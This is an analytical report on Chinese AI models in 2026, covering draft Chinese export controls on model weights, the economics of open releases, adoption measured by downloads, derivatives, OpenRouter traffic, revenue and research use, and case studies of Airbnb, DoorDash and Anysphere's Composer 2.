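Evidence of travel limits on researchers is thin. The Next Web mentions in passing that China has grounded its AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits are compatible with open release because they protect unpublished knowledge about training models that the weights don't reveal.

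On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. It would require a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
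3. It ranks among the world's top ten in performance, amount of use, training efficiency or certain other respects.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs were at about a fifth of it. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the second threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, does not, but could still meet the third test, which is vague because the draft doesn't name the rankings that count.

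The treatment of these models depends on how they leave China:

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Sells access through an API or app | No licence needed |
| Runs it abroad on its own cloud | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign owner | Licence |

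The ministry says companies with automatic licences can export more or less as soon as they report, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Technology that is already public needs no licence. As a result, Moonshot could publish a new model worldwide with an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary one to install the same model privately for a single German manufacturer. ChinaTalk thinks companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

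Even so, the draft would give officials the power they lacked in July. Exporters would still need a licence, though it would be granted automatically, and a later revision could make approval for the strongest models slower or less certain. The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies. The draft bans some other exports outright, including AI tools that write and disguise malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

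A model can also fall under the rule because of its training data. The draft restricts models trained on "important data", which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that the draft exempts models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, if they meet other conditions. Some industrial data could well count as important, so a model that benefited from Luong's physical loop might become harder to sell abroad.

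The list was still a draft on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. An unnamed source quoted in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* expected the government to adopt the list by the end of the year.

One part took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they export any of the listed technologies, including by licensing a model's weights to users abroad. State media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, so the process took them less than a week. Beijing has also decided to require export licences from 29 December for certain robots, parts and software, including systems that collect data and train AI models for walking robots, according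 to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

For developers that rent chips abroad, rules on foreign servers may matter more than rules on open weights. The Standard reports that some have asked whether they may still train or run their top models on foreign-owned machines. If they need a Chinese licence to send the model abroad and the data centre needs an American licence to serve them, either government can stop the work.

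### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November without its weights, a month after the draft rule appeared. This was closer to a return to Alibaba's usual practice than to the break with earlier Qwen flagships that Stan describes. Alibaba has long published many smaller Qwen models while keeping its largest, the Max line, closed. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, was available only through Alibaba's services. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with public weights.

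The draft rule does not convincingly explain the decision. Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, is above the size threshold, but open releases would receive licences automatically under the draft. Moonshot published the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when the registration requirement was already in force. Officials may have pressured Alibaba privately, since it took part in the summer talks, but there is no public evidence that they did.

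Commercial reasons better fit Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. In July, Alibaba was trying to draw attention away from Kimi K3 and offered a preview of Qwen3.8 at a tenth of the usual price. By November it had a cheaper product to sell. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion weights per token, down from 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, and Alibaba says the average cost of a task on its own test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If it had published the weights, other hosts could have offered the same savings. The smaller open Qwen4 models had no release date at the launch, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026).

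Security concerns have had a clearer effect on what the models can do than on whether companies release them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all reduced their recent models' ability to attack computer systems. Despite making similar changes, Moonshot published its flagship model and Alibaba didn't.

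### Can free release pay for training?

A company that publishes its weights gives up some sales to other hosts and gains some from the extra attention. Suppose customers spend $T$ a year on renting the model from all hosts together, the developer's own service receives a share $s$ of that, and the other hosts pay the developer a fraction $r$ of their sales. The developer's income is then

$$T\,[\,s + r(1 - s)\,]$$

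If a developer could earn $100 million by keeping its model closed, and would keep 40 per cent of the market after publishing it, total spending on the model would have to reach $250 million for publishing to earn as much. If other hosts paid the developer a 20 per cent royalty, $192 million would be enough. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Moonshot and Alibaba now require large hosts to seek their agreement. Companies that run a published model on their own machines usually pay the developer nothing, however much they use it.

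Serving an open model can be profitable. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of service. Its chips cost about $87,000 to rent that day, and its traffic would have earned about $562,000 if every user had paid R1's full price. DeepSeek said its real income was far lower because its app and website were free and many API customers paid less. Competition between hosts has also become much stronger since then.

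The final training run is still affordable for a company of Moonshot's size. At the chip speed and the $2 rental price used earlier, a run of $10^{25}$ operations costs about $14 million and one of $10^{26}$ about $140 million. Moonshot's $300 million a year would cover the larger run, but the company also has to use that money to pay for experiments, salaries and the chips that serve customers.

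Costs will rise quickly if models keep growing. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, two to four times as many as Qwen4-Max. If each token still uses the same share of the weights, and developers increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, computation grows with the square of that size, by a factor of about 4 to 17. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Scaling up from there by that factor would bring the cost of the final run alone to roughly $120 million to $480 million. Better methods and cheaper chips will reduce that, but developers also have to pay for the research that finds those methods.

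Most developers probably can't cover such costs by selling access to an open model, so they need other funding. Alibaba can draw on its retail and cloud businesses. Start-ups rely on investors, and the $619 million that MiniMax raised would pay for about four training runs of $10^{26}$ operations. Releasing models for free helps start-ups attract investment, but shareholders will eventually want profits, and Moonshot was planning in July to go public in as little as six months.

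Small models will probably stay open, since they are cheap to train and bring developers to a company's paid services. Companies are more likely to release their largest models later, in weaker versions or under stricter licence terms, and will not release some at all. Alibaba has the least to gain from giving away its best model because it already has the customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek still get much of their influence abroad from open weights, so they have more reason to continue as long as Beijing keeps granting licences automatically.

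## How widely are Chinese models used?

Chinese developers account for over half the downloads of leading open-weight language models and about half the traffic on OpenRouter, but less than a tenth of the revenue of the best-known AI companies. These figures can all be true because each covers a different group of users. None of them measures China's share of overall AI use, though people often quote them as if they did.

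### What counts as a download

Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, whether or not anyone then uses the model. Many software teams run automatic tests after every change to a program, and if each test downloads a small model again, a team that makes 40 changes a day adds about 10,000 downloads a year. Bots inflate the count further. But a bank that copies a model to its own servers once and lets 20,000 employees use it may add only one download. Cloud companies that keep their own copies of popular models can likewise serve many users without adding a download for each one.

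In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tried to reduce this noise by tracking only language models, about 1,500 of them released since ChatGPT, and removing unexplained spikes from the older data. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

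China's lead in model downloads comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen family had 942 million, about 82 per cent of the Chinese total. The other Chinese developers together had roughly 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's ageing Llama models (476 million).

China's lead in downloads is also a lead in small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data.

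Downloads tilt even more towards small models in Hugging Face's own summer 2026 report, which covers every kind of model. Models with under 1 billion weights have 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion have 1 per cent, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Many of the tiny models cannot hold a conversation. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is equal to 70 per cent of the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues counted for 851,000 models over five years in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), so totals from different studies are rarely worth comparing.

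The most advanced Chinese models hardly appear in these numbers. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described adoption of Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax models at the start of 2026 as looking like "a rounding error". DeepSeek is the exception, with 47 per cent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion weights. But few people can run a model of that size themselves, so downloads are poor evidence of how many people use it.

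### Comparing large models with small ones

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). It divides a model's downloads by those of a successful model of similar size at the same age:

$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D(m,t)$ is model $m$'s number of downloads $t$ days after its release. $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the tenth-highest number of downloads at that age among the leading models in the same size class, $b$. A score above 1 means that the model would have made the top ten. For example, the tenth-placed model in the class with 1 to 5 billion weights had 500,000 downloads after 30 days. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8 at that age, so it had about 2.4 million downloads.

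American models do much better by this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60. Among the largest Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5 fell from 20.2 after 30 days to 7.4 after 90. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 to 0.8 over the same period.

The scores depend heavily on how popular the other models in a size class are. In gpt-oss-120b's class, 100 to 250 billion weights, the tenth most-downloaded model had only 3.5 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 39.4 million in the 1-to-5-billion class. RAM can also understate models that gain users slowly. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the period that Lambert and Brand monitored, yet by May it was the fourth most-downloaded model in its class. Still, the scores are some reason to doubt that developers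 prefer Chinese models at every size.

### Three totals for Qwen

Press reports in August 2026 gave Qwen two or three times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand had.

| Source of the count | Qwen downloads | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | 942 million | November 2023 to March 2026 | Language models on Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, summer report | 2.045 billion | January to July 2026 | Qwen models on Hugging Face |
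| Alibaba | Over 3 billion | Cumulative | All platforms |

*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on the website of CCPIT, a Chinese trade body, compares Hugging Face's download figure for Qwen with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. These figures cover only 2026, so Meta's total is smaller than the 476 million downloads that Lambert and Brand give for Llama since 2023.

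Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February. Seven months at that rate would total about 1.1 billion, roughly half of Hugging Face's figure. Faster growth after February probably explains part of the difference. Lambert and Brand also exclude Qwen models for search and image generation, which may explain another part.

Alibaba's total of 3 billion includes downloads from other platforms, such as its own ModelScope. News outlets disagree about the period it covers. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says all 3 billion came in the past six months, while CCPIT and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* call the number cumulative. The cumulative reading fits the other data better. Lambert and Brand's figures imply roughly 0.7 billion downloads before 2026, and adding Hugging Face's 2.045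 billion gives about 2.7 billion. That leaves about 0.3 billion for other platforms and for models that Lambert and Brand left out. If the 3 billion covered only six months, the other platforms would have needed about a billion downloads.

China leads in all three of the following counts, but its share also changes with which models are included. It is 56 per cent of all downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put it at 41 per cent over the past year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* counts only downloads in a model's first year and gives China 44 per cent for 2025, the United States 28 per cent and models uploaded by individual users 14 per cent.

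### What people build on

Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives should be better evidence that people wanted that particular model. By Lambert and Brand's count, the Chinese share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. Qwen alone had 69 per cent, so all other Chinese model families together accounted for about 1 per cent.

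The summer report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. The steady rate suggests that developers build on Qwen more out of habit than excitement about new releases.

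Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, a figure that isn't limited to Hugging Face. Counts on Hugging Face also depend on how a derivative is defined. In the spring, the site counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags.

Many derivatives involve no new training. Hugging Face hosts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, and Qwen published only 54 of them. If the summer total includes all these conversions, nearly a fifth of Qwen's derivatives are the same models in another format. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and count only derivatives with more than five downloads, which is a low bar. Eighty-six per cent of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

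The public count of derivative models leaves out private ones. An insurer that fine-tunes Qwen on its own claim letters, for example, has no reason to publish the result and may have good reason to keep it private. The count therefore omits most of the models that businesses depend on, while including many experiments that nobody uses.

### Half the tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, measures use more directly by counting the tokens its customers send and receive. Its traffic grew from 7.18 trillion tokens in one week of November 2025 to 210 trillion in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

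Two reports on the same week in October give very different impressions of China's lead. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (Dong-Ilbo, 2026) reports that Chinese models received about 48 per cent of requests, compared with 40.3 per cent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined.

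The ratios most likely differ because the larger one covers only the most popular models. Yicai Global, reporting the same weekly series in November, says its national totals come from the top nine models. The six Chinese models in that group handled 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones 19 trillion. Lower-ranked models, which neither total includes, handled the other 80 trillion, or 38 per cent of all traffic. American customers' tokens may be spread over more models. Counts of requests and tokens also differ, because a coding agent can send hundreds of thousands of tokens in one request.

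The Chinese share has probably grown since then. DeepSeek's newest model handled 100 trillion tokens in one week at the end of November, and about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic went to Chinese models, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

Some of these customers are outside China. Chinese models accounted for about 58 per cent of the tokens used by American companies on OpenRouter in July 2026, up from under 10 per cent in early 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* (2026). Moneycab's *Chinas KIs überrollen Deutschland und Europa* reports that a study for Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation found the same share across the European Union in July and August, and 61 per cent in Germany. The EU figure was about 15 per cent a year earlier.

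But OpenRouter's customers are unusual, because the service mainly attracts people who want to switch models and compare prices. A large company that has a contract with Anthropic or uses GPT through Microsoft's cloud normally has no need for it, and neither does someone who uses the ChatGPT app. OpenRouter also doesn't record the use of models that companies run themselves, so its data misses some use of Chinese models too.

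Models can gain or lose popularity there within months. In Lambert and Brand's data, which cover only the ten most used open models each month, Meta's models had 37.4 per cent of open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2 per cent by January 2026. Some of the traffic is also free. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra entered the top ten at the end of November, while Nvidia was offering free access.

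### The claim about 80 per cent of start-ups

In August 2025 The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying there was an 80 per cent chance that a start-up pitching to his firm was using a Chinese open model. Journalists and politicians often leave out that context and say that 80 per cent of American AI start-ups use Chinese models.

Casado later explained that he meant 80 per cent of those that used open models at all, which was 20 to 30 per cent of applicants, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. Dir.bg's *Китай оглави класацията за AI модели с отворен код* (2026) carries a version of the remark with 20 per cent. The share of all start-ups is then

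$$0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16$$

or 16 per cent, and 24 per cent at the upper end of Casado's range. The firm itself now words the claim more carefully. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* applies the 80 per cent only to "developers building with open source tools".

Even the corrected figure is more than a year old and is one investor's impression of the companies that approached his firm, not a survey. OpenRouter's figures suggest that the share has risen since, but they measure tokens, not companies, and a few start-ups that use coding agents heavily can use more tokens than a thousand others.

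### How much cheaper are they?

Price is the usual explanation for the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) says that tokens from premium developers cost 10 to 30 times more than those from other developers. In October, DeepSeek advertised prices as low as $0.15 per million input tokens, while Anthropic advertised $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 27 times as much.

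List prices leave out how many tokens a task uses, and how many of those the host charges for at a discount:

$$\text{cost of a task} = n_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Each $n$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is a price per token. Cached tokens are input that the host has recently processed and can partly reuse, such as a long document that an agent sends again at every step. Hosts charge much less for these tokens.

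CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in both ability and price. The comparison covered only tasks that both models solved, so it excludes the cost of failed attempts. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
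|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

At these prices, which model is cheaper depends on the task. A task with 10,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs about 5.2 cents with either DeepSeek or GPT-5.4 mini. If DeepSeek needs 30 per cent more output, its cost rises to 6.3 cents. But if both models also reread a million cached tokens, as a coding agent might, DeepSeek costs 6.7 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 12.8 cents.

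The thirtyfold saving is therefore available only to customers who were paying for a flagship model they did not need, and they could also have saved a good deal by switching to a cheaper American model. Switching from Opus 5.5 to GPT-5.4 mini cuts the price of new input about fivefold, and switching again to DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4.1-Flash, cuts it another fivefold. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash beats leading American models at software development in the company's own tests. If that holds for a customer's work, the customer can get most of the saving without losing quality, but developers' own tests have overstated the performance of Chinese models before.

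In July 2026, Tunguz, an American investor, compared more expensive models and found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2 when there were nine input tokens for every output token.

Caching can make the price differences look even larger. On OpenRouter, customers of DeepSeek's newest model pay an average of about $0.0094 per million input tokens, because most of their input is cached and more than 40 hosts compete on price. The $4 list price of Opus 5.5 is about 425 times as high, but Anthropic's customers also pay less than the list price for cached input.

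### Who gets paid

In September 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated the annual recurring revenue of eight AI companies, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

| Company | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | About $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
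| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

The six Chinese companies have combined revenue of $10.5 billion, a tenth of the two American companies' $105 billion. Epoch AI estimates the Chinese total at $11 billion and the American total at the same $105 billion, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*. That article puts DeepSeek's expected revenue at $1 billion, which by itself would account for the difference between the two Chinese totals. Moonshot's revenue has more than tripled since June, so the Chinese total may be rising quickly. Both estimates leave out Google, and including it would lower China's share.

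The Chinese share therefore depends very much on the measure:

| Measure | Chinese share | American share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open language models | 56% | 35% | To March 2026 |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face | 70% | About 26% | February 2026 |
| Requests on OpenRouter | About 48% | 40% (three companies) | October 2026 |
| Revenue of the eight companies | 9% | 91% | September 2026 |

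Much of the contrast arises because the rows cover different models and users. The first two rows cover only open-weight models, so they leave out the most successful American products. OpenRouter's data include closed models, but few of the big companies and ordinary subscribers who provide most of American developers' revenue.

Differences in price make token counts a poor guide to spending. In the last week of November, DeepSeek's newest model handled about 15 times as many tokens on OpenRouter as Claude Opus 5.5. If all of these tokens had been new input at list price, DeepSeek's would have cost $15 million and Claude's $26 million. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese models grew to more than half of its traffic.

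Some of the money spent on Chinese models also goes to companies other than their developers. On one day in September, hosts other than Z.ai served 75 per cent of the GLM-5 tokens on OpenRouter, and at least one host was selling DeepSeek V4 Pro at 87 per cent below the official price. But this explains only part of the revenue gap. Even if the six Chinese developers received just a quarter of all spending on their models, which is surely too low for ByteDance and its closed models, customers would be spending $42 billion a year on Chinese models, less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in. That estimate excludes what companies spend on chips and electricity to run the models on their own machines, an amount outsiders don't know.

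## What have researchers and companies built on Chinese models?

Researchers and companies have mostly used Chinese models to study AI itself or to do existing kinds of work more cheaply. The clearest case of something new is Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The best-known discoveries by AI in mathematics and computer science in 2026 came from closed American models.

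### Using a model and inventing with it

An insurer uses a model when it drafts letters with Qwen, and adapts one when it fine-tunes Qwen on its own claims data. Fine-tuning may give the insurer a better tool without it having invented much. It has invented something if it can do what nobody could before, such as catch a kind of fraud that every earlier system missed.

Even a real invention is evidence about Chinese models only if it depended on them. The insurer might have done just as well with a closed model, or with Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss.

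Good evidence that Chinese models made a difference would be a product that its makers built on one after failing to build it on an American model, or a company that got worse results after giving up a Chinese model. Download counts cannot show either. Patents might, but American patents almost never name Qwen or DeepSeek, and it is unclear why.

### What scientists use

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), the largest study of research use, searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of 98 language model families. It found possible matches in about 340,000 papers, but many were false positives. For example, "Solar" is a language model but the word usually refers to sunlight, and a paper can mention GPT in its introduction without using it.

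Dunivin trained three classifiers, small programs that sort passages of text, to remove the false leads. The first decides whether an ambiguous name refers to a language model. The second decides whether the researchers used the model or only mentioned it. The third finds disclosures that researchers used ChatGPT to help with the writing, because this doesn't show how they did the research.

To get enough training examples for the first two, Dunivin labelled 150 passages by hand for each task, checked that DeepSeek V4 Flash gave nearly the same answers, and had it label 1,500 more for each. The second classifier agreed with DeepSeek's labels on 89 per cent of passages it had not seen in training. A paper counts as using a model if just one passage gets through, and the average paper in the final set has 14 passages, so mistakes are more likely to credit a paper with a model it didn't use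 than to miss one it did.

This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. About 40 per cent use a single model family, which usually means the authors picked one tool for a job. The others use several, often to compare models. The table gives each family's share of the 2026 papers in both groups.

| Model family | Papers that use one family | Papers that use several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
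| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

GPT's share of the single-family papers has fallen steeply from 80.9 per cent in 2023. Open-weight models from all countries now account for 44 per cent, and Chinese models make up about three fifths of that.

Dunivin then examined who chose the Chinese models, using the 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author's institution was available. Dunivin estimated the following shares for 2026, adjusting for publication date and research field. The last column is the remainder.

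| Authors | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Scientists with no observed link to China have adopted Chinese models quickly, as their rate of use in 2023 was only 0.3 per cent. But they are still twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open-weight model and almost eight times as likely to choose a closed one. Chinese institutions produced about a quarter of the 2026 papers in this sample, so at these rates they account for roughly half of all papers that rely on a Chinese open-weight model. The shift is global, but it is much weaker outside China than Qwen's overall share suggests.

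The difference between the two groups may not mean that Chinese scientists think more highly of Qwen. Some have fewer alternatives. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China. Language and colleagues' habits may also matter, and Dunivin could not separate these reasons from price or quality.

The split between China and elsewhere is uncertain because only 39.5 per cent of the 2026 Qwen papers had a known author country. Papers whose first or last author had a Chinese name were less likely than others to have a known country that year, so the papers without one may come disproportionately from China. If they do, Chinese institutions account for more than half of the 2026 Qwen papers.

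The study is better evidence of use than of invention, because a paper that tests whether Qwen makes arithmetic mistakes counts as much as one that finds a new drug with Qwen's help. Computer science is the main topic of 56 per cent of the single-family papers and 71 per cent of the others, while medicine is the main topic of 12 and 7 per cent respectively. Qwen has clearly become a standard test model for AI researchers, who often develop new methods on it first.

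With a model's weights, researchers can keep the exact version they tested, retrain it and examine its internal values as it runs, which they cannot do with a closed service. But Llama also allows this, and its share of single-family papers fell from 12.0 to 8.6 per cent between 2025 and 2026 while Qwen's rose, so some researchers have probably just switched from one open model to a better one.

### Airbnb and DoorDash

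The best evidence about companies is in *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026), published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere. Their two Republican chairmen wanted to show a danger, and the report calls the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake examples of Chinese success in AI for the whole picture. That warning applies here because Airbnb and Anysphere attracted attention only after their use of Chinese models was public.

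Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on an American service provider's computers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for this work because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025). Airbnb also told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility.

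To see roughly how much cost could matter at this volume, suppose each of Airbnb's daily summaries takes 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output (both figures are invented). At current list prices, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $3.3 million a year and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol about $820,000. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 billion operations per token. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one H100 could do three quarters of the work, so eight would leave plenty of capacity for busy hours and for generating text, which is slower than reading it. At $2 an hour each, the eight chips would cost about $140,000 a year, plus pay for the engineers who maintain them.

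Airbnb could afford any of those bills. Qwen probably saves it money and gives it more control, but Airbnb would very likely have the summaries without it. A smaller company with the same volume of calls might be unable to afford summaries at the flagship price, so cheap models would make a new service possible. The smaller company could also get most of the saving from a cheap American model.

DoorDash's use is broader and harder to interpret. Its engineers have downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company has approved 25 Chinese model families and made what it calls "non-trivial" deployments of them, meaning it spent at least $5,000 on each in computing and serving costs. All 25 could meet that threshold for a total of $125,000, so the number shows that DoorDash's engineers experiment a lot but doesn't show that the business depends on these models. *US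 companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and the last is presumably DoorDash's.

Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. They are among the users that bring Chinese companies publicity but no income.

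DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Replacing one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months, because the company would have to adapt and test both the new model and everything that relies on its output. Neither estimate suggests that DoorDash has built anything that only a Chinese model could support. The company could also keep running the old model during the switch, since nobody can withdraw the weights.

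### How Anysphere built Composer 2

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a program in which software developers work with AI agents, went much further than Airbnb or DoorDash: it built its own model, Composer 2, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company did not disclose this when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, but confirmed it after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

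Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which it chose after comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of changing information, and how efficiently they would run (Cursor Research Team, 2026, *Composer 2 Technical Report*). Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token.

The first stage continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each programming task several times in a copy of a real Cursor session. Rewards depended on whether the code worked, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice.

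The researchers also wanted quick answers to easy requests and careful work on hard ones. They subtracted a penalty for effort $x$, a combination of the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. If $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. Going from one unit of effort to two then adds 0.17 to the penalty, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.009. Wasted effort on a simple request therefore raises the penalty much more than one more step in a long task does.

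For tasks too long to fit in its working memory, Composer 2 summarises what it has done and continues from the summary. Training rewards or penalises the summaries along with the code, so the model learns which details it will need later.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test that Anysphere made from its own engineers' work. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two well-known public tests. During reinforcement learning, the model's average success rose, and so did its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. Some researchers argue that this kind of training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. The second result suggests that Composer 2 also learned to solve new ones, although Anysphere designed and graded the test itself.

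Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, which leaves about three-quarters for Anysphere's own training. In May, Anysphere released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi weights, and its share rose to 85 per cent, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). These shares don't measure how much each company contributed to the model's abilities. Moonshot's training gave the model its grasp of language and programming, without which Anysphere would have had nothing to improve.

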